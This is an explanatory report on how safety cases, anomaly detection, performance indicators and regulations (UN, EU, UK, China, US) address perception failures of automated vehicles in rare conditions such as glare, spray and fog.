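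UL 4600 covers safety cases for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it does not apply to assisted driving. According to ANSI's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), the first edition required a safety case built from claims and supplied long lists of prompts. These lists can remind engineers to consider known hazards such as spray, but not hazards that nobody has thought of. ANSI's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) lists the third edition as the most recent.

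ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the design and testing of complete Level 3 and Level 4 systems. In the glare fragment, it is most relevant to showing that the monitor, the slowdown and the lidar work together. The University of York has published two methods with ready-made argument patterns. AMLAS covers a single machine-learned component, from its safety requirements through data and training to deployment. SACE covers the whole autonomous system and includes a stage for operation outside the intended context, so it is the most relevant to untested conditions.

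None of these documents sets a required recall or alarm time, so developers have to justify their own. Aslam and colleagues conclude that the industry still lacks a standard procedure for arguing that AI-based perception is safe.

### Where anomaly detection enters the argument

Hodge and colleagues describe how detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) input can support a safety case at each stage of development. At the design stage, engineers should set a measurable requirement for the detector, such as a maximum false-positive rate at a stated recall, instead of asking for a "robust" detector. They must also decide what the car does after an alarm, because this affects the design of the whole system.

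While collecting data, developers can use OOD methods to look for gaps. Hodge and colleagues illustrate three kinds with a European car that reads traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD, so the safety case can exclude it. A rare European sign is inside the ODD but almost absent from the training data, so developers need to collect more pictures of it. If the network has failed to learn a sign that is in the data, they need to change the training. Wrong labels in the data also weaken OOD detectors in ways that are hard to predict.

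The accuracy of OOD detection in testing can be one of the requirements for release. If the tests reveal poorly covered conditions, such as sun with spray, developers can gather more data or shrink the ODD. On the road, an OOD alarm can trigger a fallback and a recording of the scene for engineers. If the data shifts permanently, they should update both the network and the safety case.

Hodge and colleagues warn against treating a detector's recall as a level of safety, since a detector that is right 99% of the time may still fail often enough to cause serious harm. The car may handle an unfamiliar scene well, but the safety case gives no assurance of this because its evidence comes from other conditions.

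### From observed misses to a numerical bound

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, calculated a bound for the danger that a camera-based detector misses a car stopped ahead. They ran the detector on about 6,000 labelled driving images and used a learning method to sort the images into ten groups by weather, setting, time of day and image quality. The method rated the detector as reliable in eight groups, which became the ODD, and they excluded the other two. The calculation then has three steps:

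1. For each permitted group, they multiply the rate of dangerous misses by the group's share of the images. With an allowance for sampling error, the total is 0.232.
2. They assume that the car meets a stopped car every 500 metres. At 40 km/h and ten frames a second, it travels 1.11 metres per frame, so the chance of a new encounter in any frame is 1.11/500, or about 0.0022.
3. They assume that every dangerous miss leads to a crash.

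The result is 0.232 × 0.0022, or about 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per frame. If this were a crash rate, it would mean about 18 crashes an hour, more than any sensible limit would allow. Salvi and colleagues leave the acceptable limit to the user and have a safety expert review the result.

The third assumption is the main reason the bound is so high. In the same example, the tracking software loses a car only after nine missed frames in a row, and a crash follows after five more. If misses were independent, the probability of 14 in a row would be 0.232¹⁴, or about one in a billion. If a car that the detector misses once stays missed, the probability is 0.232. The true value lies between these two, and finding it would require video of many separate encounters.

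The bound also assumes that the analysis covers every dangerous kind of miss and that the images represent real driving. It doesn't apply in rain or fog, which the ODD excludes, so the car needs another monitor to detect when it has left the ODD. Salvi and colleagues also tried their learned rules as a runtime monitor within the permitted conditions. The rules raised few false alarms but caught none of the dangerous misses, a result they attribute to the detector having little room left for improvement. A neural network caught about 85% of the dangerous misses but wrongly rejected the detector's output in 77% of the images.

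### How Waymo decides on a release

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) sets out Waymo's approach, which covers hazards from the car's hardware and architecture, its driving behaviour and the running of the service. *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes how Waymo assesses the credibility of its case both top-down and bottom-up. Reviewers examine whether the claims and acceptance criteria are sufficient in the top-down review, and somebody should raise the combination of sun and spray at this stage. The bottom-up review checks whether the evidence is trustworthy and representative, for example whether the staged trucks resemble real ones.

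*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria that Waymo applies before a release. One requires simulated cars to avoid collisions that other road users start, and Waymo compares the results with a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver. Another covers availability by limiting improper stops and stranded cars. The criterion most relevant to untested conditions concerns situations with a high potential for injury. Waymo assesses how well it has covered the foreseeable ones and how fast it is still discovering new ones. A falling rate of discovery is encouraging, but under the heavy-tail argument the rate would also fall once Waymo had found the common kinds, even if many rare ones remained.

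The specialists who run each method report their results, a committee of senior managers makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides whether to approve the release. The board can attach restrictions, such as leaving denser fog out of the ODD, capping the fleet's mileage, introducing the software gradually, or assigning fewer miles to a city whose weather is less certain.

After release, Waymo monitors whether the cars perform as predicted and can suspend part or all of the service. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) already described this feedback process. It led to restrictions after the floods and closed-lane incidents of 2026, but those incidents also show that the pre-release predictions were too optimistic for these conditions.

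Other companies' documents are harder to compare. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, has published a framework built on five claims: that its vehicles are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. The framework shows which claims Aurora intends to support but not whether its evidence is good enough. Tesla runs new networks silently in customers' cars. Ullrich and colleagues report that it uses more than 200 triggers to find scenes where the networks may be wrong. This is a good way to collect rare scenes, but Ullrich and colleagues found no published argument for when such a network is safe enough to take control.

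### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, used to check a particular claim in the safety case. When the measurement crosses the threshold, developers have to re-examine the claim, even if nobody has been hurt.

In the glare example, a fleet that drives two million miles (3.2 million kilometres) a week would have about 3,200 glare episodes and, at the claimed 99% success rate, about 32 late or missing alarms. If engineers count 60 in a week, the claim is almost certainly wrong. They can't rely on the monitor to count its own misses, but they can use the time, place and direction of travel to calculate when the sun was ahead, then check the images from those times.

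Lidar recall is much harder to track. The fleet would meet a stopped vehicle in glare about once every three weeks, so 3,000 encounters would take roughly 180 years. Engineers therefore need a substitute measure, such as the distance at which lidar first detects parked vehicles beside wet roads. This measure is useful only if lidar detects parked vehicles about as well as stopped ones in the lane.

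Indicators can help catch hazards nobody has imagined if they track effects instead of causes. Objects first detected within the stopping distance, sudden hard braking and disagreements between sensors are warning signs whether the cause is spray or something new. Waymo's closed-lane incidents show the value of acting on such signs early. There were eight incidents in little more than five weeks in the autumn of 2026, so a threshold of two a month would probably have prompted a review well before Waymo stopped freeway service. Waymo does not publish its thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had set one.

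### Objections to safety cases

People who build a safety case usually want the car to pass, so they may look harder for supporting evidence than for defeaters. Waymo tries to limit this confirmation bias by having safety experts write the case independently of the people who developed and run its methods. Another internal reviewer then checks for bias. These measures help, but everyone involved works for a company that benefits from a release. Waymo (2025) reports that the testing company TÜV SÜD audited its safety-case programme through documents, interviews and checks on implementation. The audit confirmed that Waymo followed recognised procedures, but it did not test how the cars perform in glare. A public list of the defeaters that reviewers raised and the releases they changed or stopped would be more convincing evidence.

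Many safety cases also don't state how confident the reader should be in the main claim. If the five supporting claims about glare were independent and each 95% likely to be true, the probability that all five were true would be only 77%. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet combine all the risks of a driverless car into one figure, so Waymo combines its twelve criteria by judgement. This is defensible, since an invented probability for unknown hazards would give false precision. But developers can still quantify individual claims and show which errors would change the decision, as in the spray example.

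Outsiders can rarely examine a complete safety case. Waymo (2023) argues that safety cases can give regulators an unprecedented view of how companies decide that a car is ready, and that a good case must justify its own criteria and methods. Yet the company's published criteria omit numerical targets, because Favarò and colleagues think industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. Companies also have legitimate reasons to protect trade secrets and security details. Despite both concerns, they could still publish a target for a single condition and the number of independent tests behind it.

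Finally, good results for a component may not make the vehicle safe. Gauerhof points out in *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* that the best method on a benchmark may not be good enough, while one with a lower average may be safe if it meets the safety requirements. A worked argument can help by showing how much each component matters. In the original glare calculation, cutting lidar misses by 90% lowers the expected number of collisions from 2.1 to 2.0 per billion kilometres, whereas halving the monitor's failures lowers it to 1.6. With spray included, the same cut in lidar misses lowers it from 3.7 to 2.2, so the component most worth improving depends on a condition the developers had not tested.

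## What do regulators require before and after approval?

Regulators judge safety arguments like the one about glare, usually without seeing the car drive in most of the conditions the arguments cover. In Europe, Japan and many other places, a public authority must approve each type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the government intervenes if the vehicles prove unsafe.

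| Rules | What the company shows about rare conditions | Who checks before use | What it reports later | Who can stop the cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 (ADS) | A safety case for foreseeable situations | Approval authority | Serious events, safety problems and trends | Approval authority |
| UN Regulation No. 171 (assisted driving) | Safe handling of common situations, with a driver covering the rest | Approval authority | Safety-critical events and trends | Approval authority |
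| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Safe and lawful driving in stated places and circumstances | The government | Information the government requires | The government |
| US federal and state rules | Nothing specific at federal level; some states require permits | The manufacturer and some states | Certain crashes, and safety defects | NHTSA through recalls, states through permits |

### The UN rules of June 2026

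On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two texts on ADS, with largely the same technical content, under different treaties. One of them, UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26, falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China. Twelve members voted for it, including the EU, Japan, the UK, the United States and China, and three abstained, according to the session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The regulation doesn't bind carmakers directly. Each member is expected to begin putting some or all of it into national law, and must give its reasons in writing if it cannot, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

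UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals. The United States and China have not joined it. The regulation is not in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified members of the text on 30 July, and it takes effect after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. A member that objects does not have to apply it. (UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gives about one month, which does not match this procedure.)

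#### The safety benchmark

Both texts require an ADS to be free of unreasonable risk and to drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver". Neither quantifies this standard. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the global regulation relies on a safety case instead of a single performance metric. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let manufacturers choose how to apply the human-driver benchmark as long as they explain their choice, and would treat no method as better than another.

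The choice of benchmark matters in rare conditions. Suppose fog limits a car's view to 80 metres. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² can stop within that distance from about 93 km/h, so a careful driver would go no faster. If the manufacturer instead compares the car's crash rate with that of average drivers, the comparison includes people who entered the fog at 120 km/h, and the car could pass while driving faster than a careful driver would.

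The January 2026 draft also stated that the driving behaviour of the ADS "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, objects that this does not account for blocked sensors, unpredictable road users and the physics of braking. An older UN rule on automated lane keeping, No. 157, forbids only collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" (copy on Lexploria). The industry is right that nobody can demonstrate compliance with an absolute ban, since by the rule of three the upper bound on the collision rate stays above zero even after a billion miles without a collision. The clause would probably matter more after a crash, because an authority could act on it without first agreeing on a tolerable crash rate.

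#### Situations and the design domain

An ADS has to handle nominal, critical and failure situations. In the example of the stopped truck, following the van in low sun is nominal, the moment the van moves aside is critical, and a broken heater behind the camera window is a failure. Glare that hides the truck does not count as a failure, so the manufacturer has to deal with it as part of driving.

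The approval process addresses rare conditions mainly through the analysis of the operational design domain (ODD). The manufacturer describes where and when the ADS can drive, identifies the situations that are reasonably foreseeable there, and shows how the car handles them and what it does at the edge of the domain. An annex to the global regulation helps by listing behaviours of other road users, covering animals in as much detail as pedestrians and cyclists. In May 2026, the group Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that they postponed the question.

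The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that "reasonably foreseeable" has no limit and that nobody has specified how many scenarios are enough. The objection is partly justified if the heavy-tail argument is right, because no list of scenarios would ever be complete. But a fixed number would allow a manufacturer to stop looking for hazards once it reached that number, even if it was still finding new ones.

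#### Audits and tests

Authorities also audit the manufacturer's safety management system, which covers how the company finds hazards, approves releases and responds to incidents throughout the life of the ADS. Auditors can confirm that somebody has the power to withdraw the fleet from flooded roads at night, but they can't establish from the audit that the cars recognise a flood.

Evidence about the cars themselves comes from simulation, track tests and driving on public roads. The authority assesses whether the simulation is credible and may run tests of its own. The January draft of the global regulation let each country decide whether to run such tests and did not precisely define the scenarios. It also required an independent review of the safety case. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the draft left unclear whether the reviewer had to come from outside the company.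 The association wants the regulation to allow internal reviewers who are separate enough from the developers.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the UN forum in March that the two texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria. Two competent authorities could therefore reach different conclusions from the same evidence on glare. A common guidance document should make this less likely, but according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the forum will not vote on it before March 2027, some weeks after Regulation 185 is due to take effect.

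### Stopping, restarting and reporting

When an ADS cannot continue, it has to hand over to a human or reach a mitigated risk condition. The UN texts distinguish features that rely on a fallback user from features that don't. Where there is a fallback user, the January draft required the car to check continuously that this person was awake and correctly seated. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed stating explicitly that if the person isn't ready when the time for the handover runs out, the ADS would end the handover and bring the car to a stop, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

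The regulatory texts set out when a stop is necessary but leave the method to the manufacturer. Draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs lists stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking space as possible outcomes, which differ greatly in risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises an SAE International proposal to clarify that any ADS leaving its ODD must aim for a safe location, whether or not it has a fallback user.

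The January draft required the car to remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent directed it to move. This rule would have applied to the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian towards the kerb in 2023. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation responded that help is slow to arrive in some places. A stationary car in a dark motorway lane may be hit again, but moving it without knowing where the injured person is can cause more serious harm.

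Recovery remains the least developed part of the requirements. The UK's list of problems in the new texts, also summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, includes the lack of any provision for reactivating the ADS after a fault clears. A robotaxi that waits out fog on the shoulder could therefore meet every requirement for stopping, but the rules do not establish when it may set off again.

#### What manufacturers have to report

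Under the draft, as summarised by Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, manufacturers have to notify authorities promptly of critical events, follow up with short-term reports on significant and critical ones, and report broader trends periodically. The draft counted injuries that required medical attention and damage that required towing. The car industry considers both thresholds too low, because a person might only need a bandage and a car might need towing only because a sensor broke. That is a fair point about severity, but a gentle collision with an object the car never detected can be more informative about perception than a severe one that no driver could have avoided.

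Proposed guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would make some perception problems reportable even without a crash. It covers degraded performance inside the declared ODD if this presents an unreasonable risk or goes beyond the expected variation. If a runtime monitor often missed glare, for example, that could qualify, but the manufacturer would have to notice the pattern and decide that the risk was unreasonable.

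Authorities have a harder time detecting stops in unsafe places. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE International points out that the regulation does not require a report when a car reaches a mitigated risk condition in an unsafe location, because the text does not define an unsafe location. SAE also notes that conflicts with other traffic on the way there do not have to be reported. A stop just beyond a bend could therefore count as a successful fallback in the statistics, and authorities would learn about it only if another reporting rule applied.

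Recorded images should make investigations easier. Amendments proposed in May would require storing them from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. At 100 km/h, a car covers 194 metres in the seven seconds before the event, so investigators could check whether a stopped truck was visible when the car was still 91 metres away, the distance it needed to stop.

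The European Commission wants to add safety performance indicators that reveal danger before a crash. It tested some on recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time left before a collision scored 0.832, where guessing scores 0.5 (GlobalAutoRegs). These indicators are useful if the car has detected the vehicle ahead. If it has missed a truck in the glare, it has no distance to record, so engineers would have to calculate the indicator afterwards from raw sensor data. The Commission also proposes that manufacturers prepare recovery plans for failures that affect a whole fleet, which would be relevant to events like the San Francisco power cut.

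### Assisted driving and Tesla's European application

UN Regulation No. 171 applies to assisted driving systems. According to its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, these systems detect and respond to common scenarios within their intended use, and they assist the driver without ever replacing them. A manufacturer therefore has to tell the driver about the system's limits and keep the driver engaged, but it doesn't have to show that the system recognises every condition it may meet.

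If a camera can fail to detect a truck in low sun, the manufacturer of an ADS needs to show for approval that the vehicle has another way to avoid the truck. In assisted driving, the manufacturer can argue that the driver would have braked, even though the same sun was in the driver's eyes. The authority should then want evidence about real drivers in glare as well as about the camera.

This division of responsibility is central to the dispute in 2026 over European approval of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which would be assisted driving in Europe too. Tesla applied through the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. When a system does things that Regulation 171 does not yet allow, Article 39 of the EU's general approval law lets a country provisionally approve it as new technology, provided test results show that it is at least as safe as the existing rules require. The approval is valid only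 in that country at first. Other EU countries may accept it, and the Commission decides, after consulting them, whether to extend it to the whole EU.

Access to the evidence is harder to settle than the legal route. Manufacturers have legitimate reasons to keep test data confidential, and mutual recognition would be pointless if every country repeated the tests. But while a second country can easily trust another authority's measurement of braking distance because it could repeat it, it can't check a judgement that drivers supervise FSD well enough without seeing the evidence behind it. Finland, for example, would need to know how much of the testing took place on snow or with the sun just above the horizon, conditions that are rarer on Dutch roads. Average results for all driving would not show this. NHTSA's unfinished investigation of FSD in glare, fog and dust is another reason to ask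 for results by condition.

A reasonable compromise would be to share the full evidence with other authorities in confidence and publish a summary with the number of tests, interventions and failures in each condition. Outsiders could then at least see which conditions nobody had tested.

### The EU's own rules, the UK and China

The EU approves driverless vehicles under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), whose current amended version dates from 24 March 2026. Like the newer UN texts, it covers nominal, critical and failure situations, but it also suggests, as an indication, that manufacturers could aim for no more than one death per ten million hours of operation.

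Under the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets a target of one death per 10 million hours takes 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles driving ten hours a day would need about eight years. As with test miles, few of those hours would fall in any given rare condition. The target is therefore useful for assessing overall risk, but the rest of the safety argument has to cover rare conditions.

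The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) has published guidance on testing by authorities and on the operational design domain (ODD), following earlier guidance on safety management and remote operation. This guidance can make approvals more consistent between countries, but it also shows how much the regulation left unspecified.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, but these requirements don't apply directly to AI in vehicles covered by the EU's vehicle approval law. Instead, the Commission must take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules. A carmaker whose perception system fails in fog therefore answers to vehicle regulators, and it has to meet the Act's robustness requirements only to the extent that the Commission includes them in those rules.

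In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and they should make roads in Great Britain safer overall. A car that drove carelessly in fog could therefore fail the first aim even if it met the second by preventing many drunk-driving deaths.

A company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the vehicle drives. In an earlier policy paper, the UK government said this could be the carmaker, a software designer or a joint venture, and that it would also check the company's reputation and finances. Under the Act, the government can suspend or withdraw an authorisation, inspectors can investigate incidents, and withholding safety information can be a crime. These rules give companies a strong reason to disclose known weaknesses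 in perception. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how strictly it will apply the principles.

China's mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, GB 44721:2026, applies to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative said it builds on the draft global regulation with more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. For example, if the fallback user of a Level 3 car doesn't take over, the car must be able to change lanes and aim for a safe stop at the roadside without blocking traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes it unsafe to reach the roadside (GlobalAutoRegs).

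These requirements prevent a manufacturer from always choosing the easiest option, which is to stop in the lane. They also place the greatest demands on perception when it may be impaired, since a lane change requires a clear view to the side and behind. For Level 3, the standard allows the ADS to be reactivated only after the driver has switched the vehicle off and on again. This rule is easy to check, but restarting the vehicle doesn't establish that the condition that caused the stop, such as fog, has cleared.

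### Self-certification in the United States

US manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, without needing federal approval first. The law requires these standards to be objective and measurable. None of them covers how well an automated driving system (ADS) perceives the road. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation quotes NHTSA as acknowledging that the data and methods needed for ADS performance standards do not exist yet.

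Most oversight therefore takes place after a car reaches the road. The federal government handles safety standards, exemptions, defects and research, and shares safety oversight with the states (Balk, 2026, *An Overview of the NHTSA Office of Automation Safety Activities*). States can issue or suspend permits, as California did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. A state without a permit system has fewer ways to intervene, so the same car can face very different controls in different states.

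An NHTSA order requires companies to report certain crashes involving an ADS or Level 2 system within five days of learning about them, and other ADS crashes monthly (NHTSA). NHTSA (2026) describes changes that reduced the burden of reporting and focused it on safety-critical information. The order covers crashes, so it would not have captured the eleven incidents in October and November 2026 in which Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes without colliding with anything. Waymo listed them in a recall filing after deciding that its cars had a defect.

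Consumer Reports wants companies to report whether the car had left its ODD, whether it asked for remote assistance and how many miles the fleet had driven with the ADS engaged. The mileage would fill the largest gap in the public record, especially if companies broke it down by weather and light. The car industry wants any new UN-style reporting to match the existing order so that companies don't report the same event twice. One form could meet both requests.

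NHTSA is also updating its guidance. The proposed chapters include work zones, emergency responders, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash, and the agency is accepting comments until July 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs). These topics closely match the failures of 2026. Because the guidance is voluntary, the companies most likely to follow it are probably those that already take the problem seriously.

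The US voted for the global regulation. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported the vote but argues that NHTSA has no legal authority to review safety cases before cars go on sale, and suggests that the agency audit documents instead. Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment a safety case could become an "unreviewed self-attestation". An audit after deployment could reveal that a safety case's argument about glare is weak, but customers would already be driving the cars in those conditions.

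### How should authorities assess end-to-end systems?

Much of this oversight depends on the manufacturer being able to explain why a car failed. End-to-end systems make that harder because they may not produce a list of detected objects. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN group identify the main issues with such systems and discuss what requirements they might need before amending the rules. It acknowledged that these systems respond flexibly and depend less on detailed maps, but listed concerns about the transparency of their decisions, reproducibility and the investigation of accidents (GlobalAutoRegs).

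After collecting comments from governments and industry, Japan reported broad agreement that Regulation 185 generally applies to end-to-end systems and that these systems should not be treated as a special case. Participants also considered explainability and root-cause analysis important. Japan now proposes moving to the second step, which could lead to changes in the regulation or its guidance, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The group has not yet agreed on what counts as an adequate explanation.

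If an end-to-end car drives between cones into a closed lane, engineers can replay the recorded scene and change one thing at a time, even without an object list. If the car stays out of the closed lane once they remove a merging lorry, it was probably avoiding the lorry, but if it still enters, it may not have recognised the closure. Knowing which inputs changed the behaviour is often enough to choose a remedy, even if nobody can interpret the network's weights. The replay must reproduce the original failure, so regulators could reasonably require manufacturers to store enough data for this.

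Another UN paper, summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained system as a new version that the manufacturer has to validate and assess again before a controlled update. Engineers may be able to show that a new cone detector leaves the rest of a modular system unchanged, but training an end-to-end system on closed lanes can also alter how the car responds to pedestrians or glare. The manufacturer then has to repeat many more tests before it can release the repair, and cars keep driving with the fault until then unless the manufacturer restricts the service.

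Japan's list also includes unknown scenarios, but end-to-end systems differ less from others on this point, because no manufacturer can test a situation that nobody has thought of. An end-to-end model might respond sensibly to a strange object that a modular system has no class for, or it might fail without the error showing in any intermediate result. Authorities can ask manufacturers of both kinds of system for the same evidence, such as results on rare scenes that the developers did not see during training, and for a safeguard that slows the car when its sensors lose range.

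### Outcome-based rules or fixed tests of perception?

The argument for rules based on outcomes is that technology and surroundings both change. A fixed test of camera contrast would be irrelevant to a car that relies on lidar in glare, and a list of obstacles from 2015 might have left out e-scooters. Owens (2025) adds that slow approval systems have held back automated driving in many countries, while the more flexible US approach makes early testing easier. If automated cars are safer than human drivers, delaying them leads to more deaths. But this argument depends on average safety and doesn't show that a particular car can handle a closed lane or a flooded street.

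Manufacturers can also train their systems for a fixed test. If every authority used the same white lorry on the same track at noon, developers would make sure their cars recognised that lorry.

Supporters of fixed tests reply that a benchmark can't protect people if no one can measure it. In a Consumer Reports survey, 59% of US adults strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles, and another 20% supported it somewhat. The survey shows demand for such a test, but not what the test should contain. The car industry also asks for objective criteria, mainly so that companies know when they have complied. The industry would find it harder to object to a clear test of detection distance than to an open-ended duty to foresee hazards.

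Such tests are practical for some conditions. In 2024, the United States adopted a standard for automatic emergency braking that covers pedestrians in the dark and specifies the speeds and targets. An authority could also stage 60 approaches to stopped vehicles in low sun, vary the vehicle and the angle of the sun without telling the manufacturer in advance, and fail any car that did not detect the stopped vehicle every time. The table shows how likely different systems would be to pass, assuming the results of the approaches are independent.

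| True rate of missed vehicles in these conditions | Chance of passing all 60 approaches |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | About 1 in 650,000 |
| 1 in 20 | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 55% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 94% |

The test would almost certainly reject a car that missed one vehicle in five before it reached customers. It could not reliably distinguish a car that misses one in 100 from one that misses one in 1,000, although the first would hit ten times as many. Fixed tests therefore make sense for excluding cars with poor perception, but the authority still needs the safety case and later reports from the road to decide whether the remaining cars are good enough.

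*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, calls the new UN rules a beginning rather than a "definitive validation" of the technology. Authorities could base further tests on failures reported on the road. After Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones in April and May 2026, for example, they could have added tests with varied lane closures and required the cars to pass them before freeway service resumed in June. Each new test would cover only a known kind of failure, but manufacturers could no longer claim to have fixed it without demonstrating the fix.
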